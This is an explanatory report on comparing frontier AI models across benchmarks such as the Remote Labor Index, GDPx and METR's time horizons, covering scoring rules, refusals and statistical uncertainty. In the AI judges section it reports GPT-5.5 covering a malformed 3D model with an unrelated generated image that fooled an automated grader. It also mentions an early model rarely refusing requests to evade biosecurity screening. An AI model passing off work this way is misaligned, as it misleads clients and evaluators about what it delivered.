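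In one project, a client wants an engagement ring redesigned around a stone of a different shape. The AI receives a photograph and a table of measurements, and has to deliver a 3D model and realistic images of the ring in two colors of gold. Human evaluators then compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the AI's work to be at least as good. This standard is slightly stricter than whether a client would accept the work, since a client might well accept something a little worse than a professional's.

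The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives these results, which Scale's human evaluators produced. The number of projects follows from the percentages:

| AI system | Automation rate | Successful projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best system when the RLI came out in 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
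| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5's lead over Opus 4.8 is about two and a half standard errors, so it probably isn't chance. Opus 4.8 leads GPT-5.5 by less than one standard error. Fable 5's first published rate, 16.1% in July 2026, covered only 218 projects because US export controls had interrupted the test. Even if Fable 5 had failed all 22 missing projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The later figure of 15.8% fits three successes among those 22.

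The last three systems in the table also had better harnesses than the earlier ones. The Center for AI Safety ran them in their developers' own coding products, with more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a critic, a separate agent that reviews the work as a demanding client would and sends it back until it approves the work or the budget runs out. The Center says this improved results, so the rise from 4.17% is not due to the models alone.

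Fable 5 also had a larger budget, up to $150 per project compared with $50 for the other two, because it costs more per token. The Center set these limits so that the models would seldom reach them. If every attempt had used its full budget, each success would have cost about $950 with Fable 5 and $600 with Opus 4.8. Actual costs were lower, but the models may still differ less in their usefulness to a client than in their automation rates.

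Fable 5.2 has since improved on these results. Mowshowitz singles out its gain on the RLI as large and important, and takes it as proof that Fable 5.2 can do work that was previously impossible for AI. This gain is the strongest evidence for the larger model in this kind of work, since the test consists of whole projects that clients paid for. It is weaker evidence about ordinary office documents, because many RLI projects involve 3D models, video or sound.

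### AI judges and human judges

The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI agent that opens the files and decides whether a client would accept them. It adjusted the agent's threshold until its overall acceptance rate for four earlier AI systems matched the humans' 3.3%. On newer models, the agent accepted far too many projects, including 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, where humans had accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, where humans had accepted 8.33%.

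GPT-5.5's work on a bathroom redesign shows how this can happen. The client wanted a realistic picture made from a 3D model. GPT-5.5's 3D model was crude and malformed, so it used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that was not based on the model. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D file in the right program, and current AI agents are still bad at using such software.

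The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the same order as the humans did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. This is somewhat reassuring for GDPval-AA, where only the order and relative distances matter. But even with a correlation that high, the judge could reverse two adjacent models, such as Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI found a similar weakness in its automated grader for GDPval, which agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often than the experts agreed with each other.

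### How the same work can have three leaders

The three scoring rules can disagree even when graders agree on the quality of every piece of work. In this invented example, three models attempt five projects, each with 10 requirements. The judge always prefers the work that meets more requirements, and the client accepts only work that meets all 10.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
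| Project 1 | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| Project 2 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Project 3 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Project 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Project 5 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Share of requirements met | 72% | 58% | 44% |
| Comparisons won, out of 10 | 6 | 7 | 2 |
| Projects accepted | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Model A leads on the rubric because it does very well on two projects. Model B wins the most comparisons because it narrowly beats A on three projects, and a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. Model C is the worst on most projects, but it is the only one that finishes a job.

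Something similar may explain the results for Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Mowshowitz finds that Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better for most purposes but is clearly better on difficult, complex or long tasks. If a judge slightly prefers Opus 5.5 on routine documents, and Fable 5.2 is much better on a smaller number of hard ones, Opus 5.5 can have the higher Elo rating while Fable 5.2 meets more requirements and completes more freelance projects. This explanation fits Anthropic's advice, which Franzen reports is to use the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most knowledge work. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as a model for "the most daunting technical challenges".

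## A benchmark whose order depends on refusals and partial credit

GDPx tests models on professional work, and the best model scored only 12% when SemiAnalysis released the benchmark in early November 2026. SemiAnalysis is a research firm that specializes in chips and AI infrastructure. Dylan Patel started it alone in 2020, and it now sells subscription research and advice, according to AI Engineer's *Semiconductor and AI infrastructure research*. It doesn't develop any of the models it ranks, so its results are independent.

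The benchmark has 206 tasks in 11 fields: chip design, hardware design, software engineering, cybersecurity, biology, materials science, finance, law, quantitative trading, alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and recursive self-improvement (AI that helps build better AI). Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) predict in *GDPx* that the first trillion dollars of AI revenue will come mainly from industries where the most capable models earn back their high cost, so they left out government, real estate and insurance. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's GDPval does include government.

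The choice of fields in GDPx depends on a forecast, and it also affects how much each kind of work counts toward the score. Chip design, alignment and recursive self-improvement are largely the AI industry's own work, so GDPx is a better guide for an AI company than for a hospital or a government office.

SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* lists 14 specialized companies as partners. Three of them worked on chip design, two on materials science and one on each of the other fields. Kan and colleagues argue that only people who know a field well can write tasks that are hard for the right reasons, rather than hard because they are unfair. These were the top four models at launch:

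| Model | Score | Fields where Kan and colleagues name it the best |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 12.0% | quantitative trading, hardware design, chip design |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 10.9% | biology, software engineering |
| GPT-6 Astra | 9.6% | recursive self-improvement, materials science |
| Muse Wonder Full | 9.0% | cybersecurity |

In finance and law, nearly every model scored exactly zero, so those fields had almost no influence on the ranking. They may become useful later, and Kan and colleagues consider this room for improvement the benchmark's main advantage.

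### The main table and the alternative

By November 26, newer models had taken the lead. GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 second with 16.4%. Gemini 4 Carbon, still at 10.9%, had dropped to fifth, just ahead of the newer Gemini 4 Neon with 10.1%. OpenAI and Anthropic held the first four places.

Kan and colleagues also published a second table that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment, where safety classifiers block some of the tasks. It also gives partial credit in law and finance, where the main table counts only complete successes. OpenAI leads in both tables.

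Lower positions are more sensitive, as the launch results show. In the main launch table, Meta's Muse Wonder Full was fourth, only 0.6 points behind GPT-6 Astra. SemiAnalysis also published an alternative launch table that left out the three fields but kept the grading unchanged. Kan and colleagues describe Meta's models as "meaningfully behind" the leaders in that table. Much of Muse Wonder Full's score must therefore have come from the three missing fields, most likely from cybersecurity, where it was the best available model by a clear margin.

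The launch version is the cleaner comparison because it changes only one thing. When a model moves up or down between the two November 26 tables, the cause could be the missing fields, the partial credit or both. SemiAnalysis could separate the effects by publishing two more tables, each with only one of the changes.

### What a refusal should count as

It makes sense to count refusals as failures, because a customer who asks a model to look for weaknesses in a network and gets a refusal has nothing to use, however much the model knows about networks. The counterargument is that a measure of intelligence shouldn't penalize a model for declining a task on safety grounds. Kan and colleagues think either table is defensible as the correct one.

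Gemini 4 Carbon had the best biology score at launch, and Gemini 4 Neon had it in late November. Kan and colleagues suspect that both led because OpenAI's and Anthropic's models refuse or block more of the tasks. A biologist who needs a working tool can still rely on Neon's lead, but it is very weak evidence that Neon is the best model at biology.

The main table is still only a rough measure of what customers get. Some organizations can use Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, and would get results that Fable's filter blocks. A refusal and a wrong answer also both score zero, although a refusal does less harm. The customer sees it at once and can try another model, but may not notice a wrong answer.

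The alternative table discards every task in the three fields, including those that every model attempted, even though safety classifiers interfere with only some of them. Leaving out only the refused tasks would keep more of the evidence, but it could reward a model for refusing. Suppose two models face 20 cybersecurity tasks. Model A refuses 10 and solves four of the rest. Model B refuses none and solves five, four of them among the 10 that A attempted. Leaving out the 10 tasks that A refused would tie the models at four, even though B solved one more.

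| Scoring rule | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as failures | 4 of 20 (20%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Each model's refusals are left out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| Only tasks that both attempted count | 4 of 10 (40%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

Model B leads under the first rule, Model A leads under the second, and they tie under the third. The third rule gives the fairest comparison of ability on the available evidence because it scores both models on the same tasks. But with 20 models, the set of tasks they all attempted might be very small, and using a different set for each pair might not produce a consistent ranking.

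### Filters and the model's own refusals

Switching off a model's safety classifiers may not be enough to keep refusals from affecting its score. Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra has weaker classifiers than GPT-6 Astra, but the model itself refuses tasks that the older model's classifiers blocked. Customers get the same result either way, but testers can't remove the newer model's refusals by switching off its classifiers, because those refusals come from its training.

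SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes this change in more detail. SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, had access to several versions of the model before its release, including one without the biological classifiers and one without any biological safeguards. One of its tests consists of requests for help evading biosecurity screening. With the classifiers off, an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused these requests. SecureBio reported this to OpenAI, which supplied an updated version that refused all of them. The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout, so a benchmark run only on those versions would have given a score of zero both before and after the change.

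SecureBio's method is the best way to measure ability in such fields, since the tester sees both what the model can do and what the safeguards prevent. SecureBio found GPT-6.2 Astra highly capable in biology, though not a distinct step up from earlier models. This supports the view that refusals lower its biology score on GDPx. However, the method requires the developer's cooperation, so SemiAnalysis would need special access from every company that uses such safeguards to rank 20 models this way.

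Counting refusals as failures also gives developers an incentive to loosen their filters, which could raise a company's GDPx score without improving the model. Customers would benefit if the filters mostly block legitimate work, but if the filters also stop dangerous requests, loosening them would reduce safety, which GDPx doesn't measure.

### How partial credit can reverse an order

Partial credit can change the ranking substantially by separating models in law and finance, where the main table shows almost no difference between them. Suppose the alternative table gives its eight remaining fields equal weight, and model X leads model Y by 3 points in each of the six fields other than law and finance. If both models score zero in law and finance, X leads overall by 2.25 points. If partial credit puts Y 15 points ahead in each of those two fields, the average difference becomes (6 × 3 − 2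 × 15)/8, or −1.5 points. Y then leads, even though neither model has completed a legal or financial task.

Whether Y deserves the lead depends on how much time its unfinished work would save a lawyer or a financial analyst, which the score doesn't measure. Partial credit is better than a column of zeros for tracking progress, because it can show improvement before any model finishes a task. But the zeros matter more when deciding whether to hand over a job completely.

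### First overall but weak in software engineering

In the subtitle of their November article, Kan and colleagues write that GPT-6.2 Astra "takes the crown but bad at SWE" (software engineering). Both can be true because software engineering is only one of 11 fields. If the fields have equal weight, a model that scored zero in software engineering would need to average only 21.2% in the other 10 to reach 19.3% overall. Similarly, if GPT-6.2 Astra were 20 points behind Fable 5.2 in software engineering, an average lead of 5.2 points in the other fields would be enough to produce its overall lead of 2.9 points.

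In the alternative table, a weakness in software engineering counts for more, since that table has only eight fields. OpenAI still comes first there.

For a company that wants a programming assistant, the software score is more relevant than the overall score, but each field contains few tasks. If SemiAnalysis divided the 206 tasks evenly, each field would have about 19, and one task would change a field's score by more than 5 points. For two models that each pass about 20% of such tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 13 points, or about 9 if comparing them on the same tasks halves the variance. A 20-point deficit would be a difference of about four tasks.

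The software tasks also come from a single partner, Datacurve, which makes DeepSWE. Datacurve may favor certain kinds of problems, and a model that does badly on them could do better on another company's tests.

### How firm the lead is

GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.9-point lead over Fable 5.2 could easily be due to chance on a test of this size. If every task is pass or fail and all tasks count equally, their scores of 19.3% and 16.4% correspond to about 40 and 34 of the 206 tasks. The standard error of the difference is then about 3.8 points, so the lead is only about three-quarters of a standard error. Comparing the models task by task would probably reduce the standard error to about 2.7 points, which would make the lead just over one standard error.

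The published scores show that these assumptions aren't quite right. Passing 40 of 206 tasks would give a score of 19.4%, and passing 39 would give 18.9%, so no whole number of tasks gives 19.3%. The same is true of Fable 5.2's 16.4% and Opus 5.5's 12.0% at launch. SemiAnalysis must therefore calculate scores another way, perhaps by averaging the fields, running each task several times or giving partial credit in some fields. Kan and colleagues say that law and finance "default to binary grading", which suggests that other fields may not.

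Averaging the fields' scores would barely change the margin of error if each field has about the same number of tasks, and would increase it if some have very few. Repeated runs and partial credit would reduce it. But for a 2.9-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, the variance would have to fall to less than a sixth of the simple estimate. Comparing the models task by task would probably only halve it.

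GPT-6.2 Astra leads Gemini 4 Carbon by 8.4 points despite its refusals. On the same simple assumptions, that lead is about 2.4 standard errors even without pairing, so it is unlikely to be chance. Fable 5.2's 5.5-point lead over Carbon is less certain, at about 1.6 standard errors without pairing and 2.3 with it. Kan and colleagues write that GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are "decisively above all other models", which is a little too strong for Fable. At launch, Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by only 2.4 points, which is less than one standard error without pairing.

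Carbon's 0.8-point lead over Neon amounts to fewer than two tasks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports the opposite order, with Neon at 61 points and Carbon at 60 on its Intelligence Index. Neither result shows that one of the two models is better. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 hold the first two places on both the index and GDPx.

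### Popular opinion and the price of a task

Many Twitter users disagreed with this order in November. They criticized GPT-6.2 Astra and praised Neon, which some called the best model in the world. Kan and colleagues reply that most of these users don't work on problems hard enough to reveal the difference, and that their opinions mainly reflect how pleasant a model is to work with. They agree that OpenAI's new models are very unpleasant. They say this is because OpenAI relied heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results, and had poor example answers for the models to imitate.

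This could well be right, but Kan and colleagues use impressions inconsistently. At launch, they were pleased that the ranking without the three fields matched their own impressions of the models. A few weeks later, when other people's impressions conflicted with GDPx, they took the conflict as a sign that those people were mistaken. The agreement with the Intelligence Index supports their ranking better than impressions do.

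Some programming results also favor Neon. According to Artificial Analysis, Neon scored 59 on the Coding Agent Index in Google's harness, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 58 in Anthropic's. Neon cost an average of $6.86 per task, compared with $15.47 for Fable 5.2 and $12.61 for Opus 5.5. Someone who mostly needs code has good reason to prefer Neon, whatever its rank on GDPx, because it gets nearly the same score at about half the price.

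SemiAnalysis also identifies the models that no rival beats on both score and cost. At launch, this group included models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek, but not GPT-6 Astra. By late November, all of its models were from OpenAI except DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, at the cheap end. Refusals may distort this comparison too. A model that immediately declines a task produces very little text, so frequent refusals would lower its average cost as well as its score on the main table.

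## METR's time horizons and the comparison of models on long tasks

Scores of 19.3% on GDPx and 49.1% on FrontierCode 2.0 aren't usefully comparable, because each percentage depends on how hard the benchmark's tasks are. METR instead reports a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled human needs for the task. The 50% horizon is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and the 80% horizon is the shorter length at which it succeeds four times out of five.

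METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the hours in a time horizon measure the difficulty of the task, so a 10-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work alone for 10 hours. When models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than humans. A task has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A typical multi-hour task is more like debugging a complicated system in which each repair reveals a new problem.

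### From timed humans to a horizon

METR starts by hiring professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and timing them as they try to finish each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that a task typically had about four attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable human times and relied on an expert's estimate.

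METR then tests harnesses on a small practice set and chooses one for the model. The harness may be general or a developer's own product, such as Claude Code or Codex, so a horizon describes an agent system that METR has tuned. The model makes six independent attempts at each task, though the data that METR (2026) analyzed in March typically has eight. A program marks each attempt pass or fail, and people review the runs in which the model may have cheated.

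The last step is to fit a curve that relates the model's success to the logarithm of human time:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the length of the task and p is the chance that the model succeeds. A better model has a higher α, and β determines how fast the odds of success fall each time the length doubles. At 50% success both sides are zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β). If h is that horizon, the same curve becomes

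p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^k), where k = β/ln 2

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and an 80% horizon of 2 hours. At 2 hours (2/10)^k must equal 1/4, which makes k about 0.86. On an 8-hour task, (8/10)^0.86 is about 0.83, so the model succeeds 1/1.83 of the time, or 55%. A rival with the same k and a 15-hour horizon succeeds 63% of the time:

| Length of task | Model with a 10-hour horizon | Model with a 15-hour horizon | Gap |
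|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 93% | 95% | 2 points |
| 2 hours | 80% | 85% | 5 points |
| 8 hours | 55% | 63% | 8 points |
| 16 hours | 40% | 49% | 9 points |

If one model's time horizon is 50% longer than another's, their success rates differ by at most 9 percentage points at any task length. The gap is hard to detect on short tasks, so the evidence has to come from long ones, and there are few of those. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, released in January 2026, has 228 tasks, of which 31 take a human 8 hours or more. If both models attempt 31 tasks of 8 hours, the standard error of the difference is about 12 points, or 9 if the results are paired by task. METR would need about 130 such tasks for an 8-point gap to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level.

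Running the same tasks more often adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian grouped attempts by model and task, and found that in 83% of groups the attempts either all passed or all failed. The fitted curves would predict about 60% if the attempts were independent. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes at the time. A 50% horizon therefore reflects how many tasks a model can do more than how often it succeeds by chance on each.

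### Leads that depend on the level of reliability

METR estimates α and β separately for each model, so two models can rank differently at the 50% and 80% horizons. Suppose the rival with the 15-hour horizon had a flatter curve and an 80% horizon of only 1.5 hours. It would lead the first model at 50%, by 15 hours to 10, but trail it at 80%, by 1.5 hours to 2. A programmer who tests everything the model writes might prefer the rival, while a company that wants to leave the model unsupervised might not.

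Most reversals of this kind in real data are probably noise. Nguyen and Fithian compared METR's method with a version, taken from one of METR's research notes, in which all models have the same slope β. Under that version, the models rank in the same order at every level of reliability. It gave better predictions than METR's method on 11 of 12 measures when they tested it on tasks left out of the fit.

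METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, although many buyers would want one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could change the result.

### Which models the intervals separate

To get a 95% interval for each horizon, METR redraws the task families, tasks and attempts at random many times and fits the curve again. These are its estimates for five models, in minutes of human time, with the old suite of 170 tasks and the larger suite that replaced it:

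| Model | Old suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |

On the larger suite, Opus 4.5's horizon is 1.5 times as long as GPT-5's, as in the worked example, and their intervals overlap from 170 to 480 minutes. Only two of the 10 possible pairs of models have a gap between their intervals, Opus 4.5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-5 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The intervals of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4 meet at 170 minutes.

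Requiring that two models' intervals not overlap is too strict here, as it is for the Epoch Capabilities Index. If one estimates standard errors from the interval widths and applies Wang's rule of thumb for pairing results by task, every model in the table differs significantly from those two or more places away, but not from the models directly above and below it. Near the top of the table, one model's horizon must be about twice another's for the difference to be significant.

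The size of a lead also depends on the tasks. Opus 4.5's horizon was 2.1 times GPT-5's on the old suite but is 1.5 times GPT-5's on the new one, mainly because GPT-5's estimate rose by 55%. METR attributes such changes mostly to the new tasks and to random variation between runs. The five models rank in the same order on both suites.

METR also changed its testing software, from its own Vivaria to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. It ran five models on the old tasks with both. The horizon of o3 was 94 minutes with Vivaria and 78 with Inspect, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 122 minutes with Vivaria and 164 with Inspect. Sonnet 4.5's horizon was therefore 1.3 times as long as o3's with Vivaria and 2.1 times as long with Inspect, on the same tasks. METR found that o3 and GPT-4o scored significantly higher with Vivaria, so part of this difference was a real effect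 of the software, but the confidence intervals are wide enough that the rest could be due to chance.

Errors in the human times matter less for ranking models than for estimating their horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for tasks with few or no timed attempts, which widened the intervals by 14%. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but it would mostly move all the models together because they face the same tasks with the same human times. The best horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had assigned its strongest people to the hardest tasks, an assignment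 that might have biased the doubling time.

### The ceiling of the old suite

On January 14, 2026, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest measured time horizon would rise from about 5 hours, set by Claude Opus 4.5, to about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, Cotra (2026) withdrew the forecast as too cautious in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By then, METR had estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

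The 95% interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The lower end is about the same as the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the newer model's horizon might be hardly any longer, or more than ten times as long. With the slope from the worked example, a model with a 5.3-hour horizon succeeds on 41% of 8-hour tasks, and one with a 66-hour horizon succeeds on 86%. Cotra, who now works at METR, didn't take the 12-hour estimate literally and wrote that the task suite was nearly saturated.

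The interval is so lopsided because the suite has few tasks that Opus 4.6 couldn't do. Only failures on the longest tasks show where its success rate drops below 50%. If a random redraw of the tasks leaves out several of those failures, the fitted curve stays above 50% across the whole suite, and the horizon comes from extending the curve past the longest tasks. Nguyen and Fithian put those tasks at about 30 hours, less than half the interval's upper limit.

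METR also knows least about how long its longest tasks take people. It had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks of 8 hours or more and used estimates for the other 26. Better data would be expensive because timing two people on each of 50 tasks that take 32 hours would require 3,200 hours of skilled work, even if nobody failed.

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its task suite. From then on, time horizons could show that the leading models were all very capable, but not which one was ahead.

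### The November 2026 update

METR's remedy was to build longer and harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. On the new tasks with checkable answers, the best public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, and horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled humans METR tested.

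The doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is in line with the earlier data. On Time Horizon 1.1, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. The older figure of seven months covers 2019 to 2025, when progress was slower.

The doubling time can also be used to convert a lead in hours into a lead in months. At the current rate, a horizon 50% longer represents about two months of progress, and one twice as long represents 3.6 months. If METR measures today's top models about as precisely as it measured Opus 4.5, it can't reliably separate two models less than about four months apart on the trend. Anthropic and OpenAI released Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra in the same month, and the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's composite index. Time horizons could show which is better only if one of them were far off the trend.

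METR has compared newer models in other ways. Before the November release of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) evaluated the model and concluded that it was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2. METR relied mainly on one task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. Speedruns of this kind challenge a programmer to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They have no ceiling at 100%, because a better model can always find a faster method, but a single task tests a much narrower range of abilities than a suite.

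METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes an experiment that compares models by how much they help people. METR randomly assigned each participant to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6. Each had eight hours of their own active time to speed up the same program for fine-tuning an AI model. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

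Random assignment makes this a fair comparison, since only chance could give one model the better programmers. The comparison also measures how much time the newer model saves on a day's work, which matters to an employer. The speed-up is not a ratio of the models' time horizons, because a person who catches a model's errors along the way can make good use of one that would fail the task on its own. This was a pilot on one optimization task, and the speed-up could be quite different for writing a new program or choosing what to research.

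### Tasks without a quick check

METR grades its tasks automatically, so its time horizons cover only tasks with a clear right answer or a measurable result. Developers can train models directly on such tasks by reinforcement learning, because a program can supply the reward. A model might therefore improve much faster on METR's suite than on jobs where success is hard to define.

The November update includes tasks that depend more on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored them and found none useful. The models also did worse than humans at rating philosophical arguments. However, Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on work that is hard to score.

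These results suggest that a model with a 27-hour horizon can't necessarily do every 27-hour job. But like the zeros in law and finance on GDPx, they don't show which model is better, because no model produced a useful design.

Human time is a weaker guide to difficulty on tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) sorted its tasks by how long a skilled user would need and measured how well five models did on them. Of the tasks that are hard for humans, 76.3% were also hard for the models. But 44.4% of the tasks that are easy for humans were hard for the models too, often because they required reacting quickly to the screen or comparing pictures, sound and text. A model's time horizon on software tasks therefore doesn't determine how long a task it can handle in an office application, and a different model may lead there.

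### Whether a tenfold increase always means the same thing

METR's curve assumes that a task gets harder for AI by the same amount each time its length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, tested this on the data from 228 tasks and 26 AIs. They let difficulty rise with the time a task takes humans, along a curve that could be steep in some places and flat in others but could never fall. Their fuller version also gave each task its own difficulty, so that one 10-minute task could be harder than another.

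The curve was close to METR's straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

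To check that the flat stretch was real, Nguyen and Fithian divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups, fitted the curves on four groups and predicted the results on the fifth. Both of their versions predicted better than the straight line on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For some of these AIs, the new estimates fell outside METR's 95% intervals.

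The flat stretch affects the size of a model's lead but not which model leads. If all models share one curve, and longer tasks are never easier on average, a more able model always has a horizon at least as long as a less able one's. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each AI's ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published estimates. This supports METR's ranking and its picture of steady progress, but it also suggests that the published numbers measure ability better than they measure horizons in hours.

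Current models are far above 30 minutes, so the flat stretch no longer affects them directly, but there could be another one higher up. If difficulty hardly rises between 10 and 20 hours, a model with a 20-hour horizon may be barely better than one with a 10-hour horizon. Where difficulty rises steeply, a small difference in hours may reflect a large difference in ability. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that new, longer tasks will continue the straight line, and recommend publishing a plot of task length against difficulty alongside the horizons. With only a few dozen long tasks, such a plot would still be rough at the upper end.

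### Naam's comparison with work inside OpenAI and Google

The most direct challenge to the use of time horizons came the day after METR's update. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compares METR's time horizons with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. He concludes that the length of task AI can handle in real research work is a small fraction of what the charts suggest, and is growing much more slowly than they show.

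For the other side of the comparison, Naam uses horizons extrapolated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. The extrapolation takes a model's score on the index and predicts what its METR horizon would be, which provides a figure even for models that METR hasn't measured. He also uses *AI 2027*, an influential scenario of very fast AI progress. These are his ratios, all at 80% success:

| Horizon that Naam compares | Multiple of OpenAI's internal horizon | Multiple of Google's internal horizon |
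|---|---|---|
| Extrapolation for the same model | 33 | 41 |
| *AI 2027* scenario | 111 | 114 |
| Extrapolation for the leading models on September 1, 26.7 hours | 133 | 177 |

The last row implies internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If Naam used the same internal figures in the first row, the extrapolation for the companies' own models is between 6 and 7 hours. So the gap between the internal data and the leading models on September 1 is four times as wide as the gap between that data and the models that produced it.

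METR's update is a reason to set aside the larger ratios. METR measured a horizon of up to 27 hours at 50% success, and the same model's 80% horizon must be shorter. If it is a fifth as long, as in the worked example, it is about 5.4 hours. The extrapolated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September therefore looks much too high, although the extrapolation was based on different tasks from METR's new ones. The 6 to 7 hours in the same-model comparison looks about right. Using 5.4 hours instead would make the ratios 27 for OpenAI and 36 for Google, so the gap would still be very large.

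### What could explain a thirtyfold gap

Part of the gap comes from whose time each organization counts. METR's human times come from people new to the task, and METR compares a 2-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could finish in that time. An engineer who has worked on a program for years might do the same job in 30 minutes. If OpenAI measured tasks by the time its experienced staff would need, a model of the same ability would have a horizon a quarter as long on OpenAI's measure.

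METR's tasks are also less messy than most jobs. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR rates each task on 16 kinds of messiness, with an average of 3.2 per task and a maximum of eight. METR has found that agents do worse on the messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. METR says explicitly that an 8-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do 8 hours of a professional's normal work. Naam agrees and credits METR with trying to close the gap between its tests and real work with its new tasks. His criticism applies mainly to forecasters who extend the trend as if the gap didn't exist.

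One of the three objections Naam lists from readers is that Epoch's index may not be the ideal measure. This is a good objection to the ratios of 133 and 177, but a weaker one to the same-model comparison, where METR's own measurements point to a similar figure.

Another possible explanation is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam has little evidence about Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable data and which redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But a lead for Anthropic could explain only comparisons with the best model from any company, not why OpenAI's models have such short horizons at OpenAI.

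The remaining objection is that some tasks are impossible, which can lower the 80% horizon surprisingly far. Suppose that a model can't complete 15% of the jobs that employees give it, however short they are, perhaps because it has no access to a file or because the research idea is wrong. To complete 80% of all jobs, it has to complete 94% of the possible ones. For the model with the 10-hour horizon in the worked example, this reduces the 80% horizon from 2 hours to 24 minutes, but the 50% horizon only from 10 hours to about 6.6. If 20% of the jobs were impossible, the model would have no 80% horizon, however capable it was.

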